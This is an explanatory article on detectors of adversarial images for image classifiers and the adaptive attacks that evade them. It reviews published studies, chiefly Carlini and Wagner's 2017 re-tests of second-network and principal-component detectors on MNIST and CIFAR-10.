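# Detectors of adversarial images and the adaptive attacks that bypass them

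## Adversarial images, detectors and attackers

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has slightly altered to make an image classifier give it the wrong label. To a person, it usually looks the same as the original. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported that an image made to fool one network often fools another with a different number of layers or different training data, a property called transfer. Defenders have tried to train classifiers that label such images correctly, and to add detectors, which are tests that accept or reject each image. Many published detectors detected the attacks that existed at the time but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence to fool both the detector and the classifier.

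### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), which software stores as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The classifier is a neural network that turns this list into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x) for an image x. A fixed function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

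$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the label is "cat".

An adversarial example is an image x' that lies close to a natural image x but receives a different label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the label is wrong, while a targeted attack, which is harder, succeeds only if the label is a specific wrong class t that the attacker chose in advance.

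Two measures are commonly used for how close an adversarial image is to the original. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The two can rank the same changes differently. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L-infinity distance of only 0.03 but an L2 distance of about 1.74, whereas switching one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures. The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest distance the attacker may use, and 8/255 in L-infinity is a standard choice for small colour images. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither measure matches human perception exactly.

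Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. A linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity distance stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the shift in the output grows with their number. With 3,072 inputs and ε at 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to apply to them, and proposed the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the classifier's loss (its measure of error) responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.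 This single step made one network mislabel 87% of its test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%, so a rule that rejected only the images on which it was unsure would have caught few of them.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats that step many times with a smaller stride. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a classifier. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the network's weights held fixed, and moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Some values may now lie more than ε from where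 they began. The projection, written Π, returns the image to the budget; for the L-infinity distance this simply means clipping each value back to the range from x − ε to x + ε. In symbols, with y the correct label:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for class t and moves downhill instead.

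On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for 7 or 20 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. They had trained their network on PGD images to make it resistant, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A robustness figure therefore means little without the strength of the attack. More recent evaluations use more steps, and the default in *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, is 100.

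Gradient steps can in principle get stuck at a poor local solution. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their attack only had to raise the classifier's loss, while an attacker facing a detector must also evade the detector.

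### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the worst image inside it. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from the 2016 paper, poses the problem the other way round and looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose class t. Gradient descent cannot handle the requirement "the label must be t" directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and offers no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the requirement with a penalty. In its L2 version, the attack solves

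$$\text{minimise} \quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

$$\ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second compares the target's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. In the earlier example, with "truck" as the target, ℓ starts at 4 − 1 = 3 and reaches zero when truck's logit equals the highest of the others.

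The confidence margin κ sets how far the target class's score must exceed every other class's score before the penalty stops decreasing. At κ = 0, the search produces an image that the classifier only just labels as t. A larger κ produces a high-confidence adversarial example, which requires a bigger change to the image but transfers more readily to other networks.

The constant c balances the two terms. The distance term dominates if c is too small, so the label never changes, while too large a value makes the search reach the target class quickly but end further from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works usually gives a near-optimal result. They found this value for each image with 20 rounds of binary search, running 10,000 optimisation steps for each value they tried. A change of variables keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1 during optimisation,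 and the attacker then rounds the result to whole pixel values.

Computing the penalty on logits rather than probabilities makes the attack much more likely to succeed. On the straight line from a natural image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability stays near zero and then rises sharply. For a loss built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ (roughly a millionth) near the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial image. Any c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end, so no single value works throughout. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, the penalty succeeded every time with logits and 44% of the time with probabilities. A defence evaluated only with the probability version would have looked strong because the attack was weak. Attackers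 face the same problem when they write a detector's score into the objective.

The two attacks also give different measures of how well a defence works. A useful defence lowers PGD's success rate within the budget or raises the average distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack needs.

### Rejecting instead of correcting

By 2017 researchers had proposed many classifiers meant to label adversarial images correctly. Most had failed, so detectors became popular. Classifiers have improved since then, but they still mislabel many adversarial images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 classifiers at the 8/255 budget and finds that they label 82% to 94% of images correctly without an attack, but only 27% to 64% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The ten models in *Auto-ART*, drawn from a public leaderboard, range from 43% to 71%. Detection seems easier than correct labeling because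 a detector only has to recognize that something is wrong with an image, not identify what the image shows.

*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) states the assumption behind that hope: adversarial images come from a different distribution than natural ones, so some measurable property should separate them. Researchers have looked for such a property in four places.

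- **A second network.** Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), attached a small network to an inner layer of the classifier and trained it to output the probability that the input is adversarial.
- **Image statistics.** In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel re-expressed each image as a sum of standard patterns, its principal components, and tested whether the patterns that matter least in natural images carried unusual weight.
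- **Position in feature space.** The last hidden layer of a classifier represents each image as a point. Reuben Feinman and colleagues flagged images whose points lay far from the training images of the class that the classifier had chosen.
- **Consistency of predictions.** Other detectors blur the image or switch off random parts of the network, on the theory that a natural image keeps its label and an adversarial one may lose it.

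Across these groups, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) also separates detectors trained on adversarial images from those trained only on clean images. The first kind needs examples of attacks to train on, so it is unclear how well it will detect attacks that were not in its training data.

### What the attacker knows

Whether a detector works depends on who is attacking. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Battista Biggio and colleagues defined attackers by what they know, and later work on detectors builds on this scheme.

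A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows every parameter of both the classifier and the detector, and can optimise an image against the two together, usually with a joint objective that rewards fooling the classifier and passing the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker usually relies on transfer, which means training a substitute detector on similar data, running a perfect-knowledge attack on the substitute, and hoping that the resulting images also pass the real detector.

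Success against the zero-knowledge attacker is the weakest of the three claims and the easiest for a new detector's designers to demonstrate. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors can look effective against attacks on the classifier alone but still fail once the attacker's objective includes the detector's score. How often real attackers have perfect knowledge is disputed.

### Measuring a detector

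Most detectors produce a score for each image and flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags, and the true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a defender usually chooses the false positive rate first. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for example, uses a separate set of clean images to set the threshold for a target rate of 2%.

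The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. It remains a popular measure. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it for detectors trained on PGD images and tested on others, including Carlini-Wagner images. But the AUC averages over thresholds that no one would use. A detector that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 5%, and everything from there on, has an AUC of 0.95 even though it catches no adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%.

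The natural measure of an attacker's success is the bypass rate, the share of adversarial images that fool the classifier and that the detector accepts. This rate also depends on the detector's threshold, so *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports attack success at a stated false positive rate, normally 5%. A success rate of 94% could mean that the classifier gave 94% of the images the target label and the detector flagged none, or that the classifier gave all of them the target label and the detector flagged 6%.

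Even a low false positive rate can be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 clean images and 100 adversarial ones, and its detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 90%. The detector flags 10,000 clean images and 90 adversarial ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. Laboratory test sets commonly contain equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and on such a set about 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

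Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts most machine-learning systems in that field at about one false alarm per hundred inputs, with rare exceptions at one per thousand. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) advise researchers to compute the AUC only up to a false positive rate that operators could tolerate, and to discuss false alarms in relation to how common attacks are.

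### The 2017 study of ten detectors

Much of the later work on detectors takes its method from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They tested the ten schemes described in the first seven papers to propose detectors, re-implementing those whose code they could not obtain. They used MNIST, which has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object at 32 by 32. Their unprotected classifiers reached 99.4% and 91.5% accuracy, respectively. They tested each detector against the three attackers in a fixed order. The zero-knowledge attacker comes first, with targeted images from the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack; a detector that misses these has already failed. Next, the perfect-knowledge attacker runs the same algorithm with a new loss written for that detector. The limited-knowledge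 attacker is tested only if the first attack failed and the second succeeded, since otherwise the outcome is already clear. This attacker trains a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality. Where classifier and detector are separate models, Carlini and Wagner let the attacker see the classifier and withheld only the detector, to isolate what the detector adds. Their main measure was the average L2 distance to the adversarial images, compared with the distance an attacker needs when there is no defence.

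## Second networks trained to recognise adversarial images

In early 2017 three groups each built a detector by making a large set of adversarial images and training a neural network to tell them from clean ones. One group added a class for adversarial images to the classifier itself, another trained a separate network, and the third attached a small network to the classifier's inner layers.

### Three designs and their claims

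Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, added an output to the classifier, so that a network for ten digits has an eleventh class for adversarial images. They trained an ordinary classifier, made adversarial versions of its training images, and trained a new classifier on both sets, with one adversarial image for every two clean ones. They added the extra class to detect adversarial images one at a time, because the statistical test they also proposed needs a whole batch.

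On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues tried the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes one pixel at a time, choosing the pixel that does most to produce the attacker's class. The new network flagged at least 99.78% of the fast gradient sign images and 83.76% of the JSMA images, along with 0.5% of clean images. Its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The extra class worked less well for a classifier that detects malware in Android apps. Most attacks still evaded it, although the number of features that a JSMA attacker had to change rose from 2.3 to 5.8. All these attacks were computed on the retrained network itself, so the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, but the attack algorithms were weak.

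Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to classify images as clean or adversarial. It reached about 99% accuracy or better on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers) against the fast gradient sign method and its targeted version. In what they called a second-round attack, they took images that already fooled the classifier and altered them again, using the detector's gradient, to make them look clean. The detector still flagged all of them, and they concluded that adversarial images are hard to disguise.

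The same procedure applied to clean images made the detector flag nearly every one. Gong and colleagues did not consider this a problem, because they wanted above all to block adversarial images. But it shows that small changes to an image could flip the detector's answer in at least one direction, from clean to adversarial. The second-round attack was a poor test of the other direction, because it targeted the classifier and the detector one after the other and never searched for an image that fooled both.

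In both papers, the networks seem to have learned the traces of particular attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector that Gong and colleagues trained at a budget of 0.03 caught 99.97% of fast gradient sign images at that budget but only 0.3% at 0.01. It also missed JSMA images unless its training set included some. When Grosse and colleagues trained their extra class on fast gradient sign images alone, it caught 9.63% of JSMA images. When they trained it on JSMA images, it caught between 77% and nearly 100% of fast gradient sign images, depending on the budget.

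In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen and colleagues built a detector that takes the outputs of a classifier's inner layers as input instead of the image's pixels. They trained a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, froze its weights, and then trained the detector, a small branch attached to one of the classifier's layers, on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. They made the adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method, a ten-step iterative version of it, and DeepFool, which repeatedly moves an image toward the nearest class boundary. A branch from a middle layer worked best against the first two attacks, and a branch from a later layer worked best against DeepFool. A later detector, Dense Layer Analysis, also learns from the classifier's inner layers.

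On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, its accuracy was at least 85% except against the iterative attack at a small L2 budget, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack at a larger budget reached 78% on those small-budget images, so they were detectable, but the first detector had not learned to detect them.

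### A weighted joint objective

Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector. This attacker maximises a weighted sum of two costs:

$$(1-\sigma)\, J_{\text{cls}}(x, y) + \sigma\, J_{\text{det}}(x, 1)$$

The first loss is high when the classifier gets the label y wrong. The second is high when the detector assigns a low probability to "adversarial", which is labelled 1 in the formula. In this simplest form of a joint objective, the weight σ runs from 0, where the attacker ignores the detector, to 1, where the attacker ignores the classifier.

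In practice, the attack took the sign of each cost's gradient separately and then added the two signs with their weights, so that a large gradient would not overwhelm a small one. At σ = 0.3, a pixel value moves by the full step if both signs agree. If they disagree, it moves by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of a step in the direction that fools the classifier. The attack needed steps of a quarter of a unit on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with one unit for the ordinary iterative method.

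When σ was 0.3 or 0.4 and no pixel value changed by more than 1 out of 255, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Metzen and colleagues, who reported this attack in the same paper that proposed the detector, responded by training the detector on images from the attack. Later defenders took this approach further.

### The re-test with a stronger attack

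Carlini and Wagner rebuilt all three detectors and confirmed that they caught nearly all fast gradient sign and JSMA images. They then retrained the extra-class network and the separate network on images from their own attack and tested them on new images from an attacker who did not know about the detector. On MNIST, the extra-class network caught 98.5% of the images and the separate network caught 98%. Both still worked when trained on images from an untargeted attack and tested on images from a targeted one.

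On CIFAR-10, these two designs could detect 70% of the adversarial images only by also flagging 40% of the clean ones. Carlini and Wagner wrote that neither paper had claimed to work on CIFAR-10, but Gong and colleagues had reported about 99% accuracy on it against gradient sign images. The gap between the two results therefore measures how much easier the weaker gradient sign attack was to detect.

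The inner-layer detector showed the same gap on CIFAR-10. It caught 99% of the images from the simple attacks, but against the Carlini-Wagner attack its true positive rate was 81% at a false positive rate of 28%. Carlini and Wagner found the detector very hard to train, even after trying several optimisers, settings and starting weights. Their figures are for the best version they obtained, and a better-trained one might do better. This matters less when the attacker knows the detector, because Metzen and colleagues had already shown that such an attacker could reduce their own version's performance to near chance.

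### Merging classifier and detector

Carlini and Wagner attacked a separate detector by combining it with the classifier into a single classifier with one more class. They could then run their existing attack on the combined classifier unchanged.

Let the classifier have N classes with logits Z_F(x), and let the detector produce one score, Z_D(x), which is positive if it flags the image and negative if it accepts it. The combined function G should choose class N+1 whenever the detector flags the image and otherwise agree with the classifier. Its first N outputs can simply be the classifier's logits. The extra output then has to be higher than the largest logit, M, when the detector's score is positive, and lower than M when the score is negative. Multiplying M by 1 + Z_D(x) achieves this, because the difference between the extra output and M is

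$$(1 + Z_D(x)) \cdot M - M = Z_D(x) \cdot M$$

and for positive M this has the same sign as the detector's score. The combined function is therefore

$$G(x) = \big(Z_F(x)_1,\; \ldots,\; Z_F(x)_N,\; (1 + Z_D(x)) \cdot M\big)$$

For example, a classifier might have three classes with logits of 5, 8 and 2. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra output is 1.5 × 8 = 12, which is the highest of the four, so G labels the image adversarial. If the detector's score is −0.25, the extra output is 0.75 × 8 = 6, which is lower than the second class's 8, so G assigns the image to the second class.

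The formula fails if every logit is negative, because multiplying a negative M by a number above 1 makes it smaller. An attacker can avoid this by adding the same constant to all the logits, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

The attack now runs on G in place of Z. Suppose the attacker wants the third class. At the start, the target's logit is 2 and the highest other output is the extra class at 12, so the penalty is 10. Gradient descent therefore lowers the extra class's output first, mainly by making the image look cleaner to the detector. Once the detector's score has fallen to −0.25, the highest other output is the second class at 8, the penalty is 6, and gradient descent starts changing the classifier's logits. If a later step makes the image look suspicious enough that the extra class is highest again, gradient descent goes back to lowering the detector's score.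 The search might end with logits of 5, 6 and 7 and a detector score of −0.25. The extra output is then 5.25, so the target class has the highest output and the image fools both networks. The attacker never has to choose a weight like σ, because the penalty always depends on whichever competing output is currently the largest.

The confidence margin κ carries over as well. When the target class has the highest logit, the extra output is lower than that logit by the product of the logit and the absolute value of the detector's negative score. With a target logit of 8 and κ = 2, the search continues until the detector's score is −0.25 or lower. The detector therefore accepts high-confidence images by a comfortable margin.

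G also has to be roughly linear, because the attack's single constant c cannot suit a penalty whose slope varies by several orders of magnitude. Using the detector's probability instead of its score would cause this problem. At a score of 10, the probability is 99.995% and its slope is about 0.00005, while at a score of 0 the slope is 0.25, more than 5,000 times as steep. The attacker would have almost no slope to follow when the detector confidently flagged an image. G is a product of two scores, so it is not strictly linear, but neither score flattens out as the probability does.

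### How much further the attacker had to go

The extra-class network already had N+1 outputs and needed no merging, so Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly. They attacked the other two through G. The attacks on the extra-class and separate networks succeeded on every image, and the attack on the inner-layer detector defeated it completely. The attacker had to change the image somewhat more.

| Detector | Images | Mean L2 distance, no detector | Mean L2 distance, with detector | Increase |
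|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Inner-layer branch (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

The 34% increase is small in absolute terms because the original distance was very small. A distance of 0.227 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and Carlini and Wagner could not tell the resulting images from the originals. When they attacked the other two designs on CIFAR-10, the distance rose by less than 5%.

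### Attacking without the detector's parameters

A defender could try to keep the detector secret. Grosse and colleagues tested this on MNIST by attacking a substitute network, trained on the same data and with its own extra class, and passing the resulting images to the real network. Only about 6.7% of the images made with JSMA got past it.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the idea with a stronger attack and gave the attacker less information. They split the training data in half, trained one extra-class network on each half, gave the attacker full access to the first network and tested the images on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.3. The same experiment on classifiers without the extra class also gave 98%, at a distance of 5.1, so the extra class increased the distance by only 4%. Denying the attacker access to the target network increased it much more.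 An attacker with full access to an undefended classifier needed a distance of only 2.05, and relying on transfer more than doubled that, with or without the extra class.

The separate network gave identical results. With the inner-layer detector, images that only just passed the attacker's copy also passed the real detector 84% of the time. A larger confidence margin raised this to 98%, but increased the distance from the original images by 28%. Carlini and Wagner reported this test on MNIST, whereas Metzen and colleagues had designed the detector for CIFAR-10, so the result is weaker evidence about how the detector performs on CIFAR-10.

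In a revised version of their paper, Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that optimisation-based attacks break their defence, and noted that such attacks take more computation.

### Why the second network inherits the weakness

Of the ten schemes Carlini and Wagner tested, those that relied on a second network were the least effective. They explain that since adversarial images can fool one network, it is unsurprising that they can fool two. Like the classifier, the detector is trained on examples and its output changes smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker can follow its gradient just as easily. The two networks can also be combined into a single classifier, G.

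Adding more detectors of this kind does not help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined the separate network, the inner-layer detector and a detector by Feinman and colleagues, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. Of the images made to evade the inner-layer detector, 51% also evaded the separate network, and 43% of those made to evade the separate network also evaded the inner-layer detector. An attacker could target the highest of the three scores, and the combination was not significantly more secure than the individual detectors.

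Second networks are still common. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists them as one of three current families of detectors without formal guarantees, and notes that an attacker who knows about them may still evade them. They are also used where nobody is trying to evade them. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), physicists trained such a network on simulated particle collisions and then ran it on real ones, where it wrongly flagged some unaltered events.

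The argument from inherited weakness is not a proof, however, because G gives the attacker a single function to optimise but does not guarantee that any image within the budget fools both networks. As Metzen and colleagues pointed out, the images that fool both are only a subset of those that fool the classifier. The size of that subset depends on training, and these three detectors were trained only on attacks that were not designed to fool them. Including attacks aimed at the detector can lower the bypass rate. In *Learning to Verify*, one detector's bypass rate rose from 53.80% to 99.80% when such attacks were left out of training.

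*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) trains a classifier using a bound on the worst loss that any change within the budget could cause. The bound can also serve as a detector that flags every adversarial example in the test set, with some false alarms. On MNIST, the trained classifier's error is provably below 5.8% for any attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1.

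A later version of the extra-class approach also has such guarantees. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, trained networks with several "abstain" classes and certified that adversarial images within the perturbation budget receive either the correct label or one of those classes. Adding more abstain classes was not enough, because the network did not make full use of them, so they had to change the training to correct this.

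## Tests on pixel statistics and principal components

Other early detectors used a hand-chosen measurement that was expected to have unusual values for adversarial images, instead of a second trained network. Most of these measurements were based on principal components, either of the pixels or of a classifier's inner layers. Grosse and colleagues instead compared whole batches of images.

### What principal components are

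Principal component analysis (PCA) describes each image by its position along a fixed set of directions, called components, which are computed from the training images. In images of only two neighbouring pixels, for example, the pixels usually have similar brightness, so the images vary a lot along the direction in which both pixels brighten together and very little along the direction in which one brightens while the other darkens. The first component is the direction along which the training images vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. An image's coefficient on a component is its position along that direction, measured from the average image. An MNIST image has 784 components and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, one for each pixel value.

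Whitening divides each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training images. Suppose natural images have a standard deviation of 0.3 along the first component and 0.01 along the last. A shift of 0.03 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first component, but three standard deviations along the last. A change too small for a person to notice can therefore stand out in the late components.

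Hendrycks and Gimpel built their detector on this effect in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. They whitened each image, computed the variance of its late coefficients (from about the 700th onward on MNIST and the 2,500th onward on CIFAR-10), and treated a high variance as a sign of an attack. The detector's AUC was 1.00 on both datasets against the fast gradient sign method. It was 1.00 on MNIST and 0.928 on CIFAR-10 against an iterative attack.

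Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They added penalties to the attack's loss that rise without limit as the late variance approaches one standard deviation above or below the clean average. This attack found no adversarial images on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it failed for 92% of the starting images. They still warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

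### The black border of MNIST

On MNIST, the late variance of every fast gradient sign image was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. Carlini and Wagner traced these values to how the dataset was built. Each image is a smaller picture of a digit centred on a 28 by 28 grid, so most border pixels are zero in nearly every image. The last components consist almost entirely of these border pixels. The last 74, which make up most of the roughly 85 components that the detector used on MNIST, together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Whitening divides their coefficients by numbers close to zero, so a faint grey mark on the border produces an enormous value.

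Typical attacks leave such marks because their objectives don't penalize them. The detector therefore caught images from the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST when the attacker did not try to evade it. A rule that flagged any digit with a grey border would probably have caught mostly the same images.

CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border. When Carlini and Wagner compared the average size of each coefficient in natural and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, they found no detectable difference. The original test used the variance of whitened coefficients instead, and its attacks also made larger changes to the images. The fast gradient sign images that Hendrycks and Gimpel made for CIFAR-10 changed pixel values by 10/255, an L2 distance of about 2.2. Their iterative images had an average distance of 0.43 in a related experiment with the same step size. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed only 0.169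 on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, so there was much less to detect.

Some detectors still used late components after this result. For example, *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) randomly alters an image's late components to check whether the image lies near a boundary between classes.

### Attacking through the early components

An attacker who knows about the detector can leave the late components alone. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the component directions. Instead of adjusting the pixels directly, the attacker searches for k numbers z₁ to z_k and builds the image

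$$x' = x + \sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j u_j$$

The principal components are orthogonal, so moving an image along the first k does not change its coefficients on the rest. If k is below 700 on MNIST, the adversarial image gets the same score as the original, apart from small effects of rounding the pixel values. The detector flags it only if it would also flag the original, so changing the threshold does not help.

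Carlini and Wagner used this method to make adversarial images that the detector missed. Such images therefore existed, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had failed to find them because their search was weak. On MNIST, their penalties probably allowed such a narrow range of variances that an ordinary step in pixel values moved the variance outside it.

The restriction could still have made attacks much harder. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) proposed a defence that relied on this difficulty. The defence is a classifier rather than a detector, and it uses only the first k components of each image, so changes to the other components have no effect on it.

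They explained the idea with a linear classifier. A component with little variance can influence the label only if the classifier gives it a large weight. If one component has a hundredth of the variance of another, it needs ten times the weight to have the same influence. The most efficient attack changes each component in proportion to its weight, so it relies heavily on low-variance components. Removing them greatly reduces the attacker's influence on the label while discarding little of the classifier's information.

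For a linear classifier on MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues kept 80 principal components. This raised the L2 distance needed to make the classifier mislabel half the test images from 0.16 to 0.95, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 91.5% to 90.6%. The gain was smaller for a neural network with two hidden layers using 40 components. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack, run with full knowledge of the defence, needed a distance of 2.16 instead of 1.5 to succeed on 90% of the images. Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledged that the defence gave a convolutional network only a marginal benefit.

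Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of the two-hidden-layer network, using between 9 and 784 components, and ran targeted attacks on each. The network with 25 components was the hardest to attack. To fool it, images had to be moved nearly three times as far from the originals as for the network with all 784. But it was still easier to attack than almost any undefended convolutional network, and it was less accurate, at about 97% compared with 99.5%.

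The comparison is not entirely fair to PCA, because a convolutional network relies on the arrangement of neighbouring pixels, which a list of coefficients does not preserve. Carlini and Wagner therefore also tested a version that reduces an image to its first components, reconstructs an image from them, and passes it to a convolutional network. This version was no harder to attack than the same type of network without the reduction. Since such a classifier ignores the late components, the smallest change that fools it alters only the early ones. Attackers therefore need little or no extra distortion to avoid the components that the Hendrycks and Gimpel detector examines.

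### Components of the inner layers

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied PCA to the outputs of a classifier's inner layers. In one late layer of an ImageNet classifier, some adversarial images had coefficients five or ten standard deviations from the mean on the late components. A detector using these coefficients was more than 99% accurate. Li and Li rejected it because the late components hardly affect the label and an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the signal from them. Carlini and Wagner later exploited the same weakness in the detector that applies PCA to pixels.

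Li and Li instead collected statistics from the convolutional layers, where each filter produces a grid of values, one for each position in the image. They recorded the minimum, maximum and quartiles of these values, along with the average size of the whitened PCA coefficients. A linear classifier at each layer then predicted whether the image was clean.

They arranged these classifiers in a cascade. Each stage accepts the images it classifies as clean and passes the rest to the next stage, so the cascade rejects an image only if every stage flags it. On one network, the first stage could accept more than 80% of clean images without letting any adversarial ones through. Against the attack from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the full cascade was about 83% accurate on one ImageNet classifier and 91% on another.

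Li and Li also argued that statistics such as maxima and percentiles would block attacks that follow gradients. These statistics offer less protection than that suggests, because the maximum of a list has a slope with respect to its largest value, and the Carlini-Wagner penalty itself contains two maxima.

Carlini and Wagner found that the cascade performed poorly even against an attacker who ignored it. They trained it on images from their own attack and tested it on new ones. On MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial images but also flagged 37% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and flagged 40%, not much better than guessing. For the whole cascade, they reported false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

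The whole-cascade figures are less reliable, because Carlini and Wagner described a cascade that rejects an image if any stage flags it, whereas Li and Li's rejects an image only if every stage does. If five independent stages each had the first stage's MNIST rates, a cascade that required only one flag would reject about 90% of clean images. Requiring all five flags would reduce that to under 1%, but the cascade would then catch only about 9% of adversarial images. The cascade does badly under either rule because its stages barely separate clean and adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the test on ImageNet, where Li and Li had reported their results, but pointed to earlier work showing that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack.

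### Comparing a whole batch

Grosse and colleagues proposed a test for an easier problem, in which the defender has one set of images known to be clean and must decide whether a second set is entirely clean or entirely adversarial. A difference too faint to detect in one image can become clear when averaged over hundreds. But the test cannot identify which images in a mixed batch are adversarial, and an attacker may need only one image to succeed.

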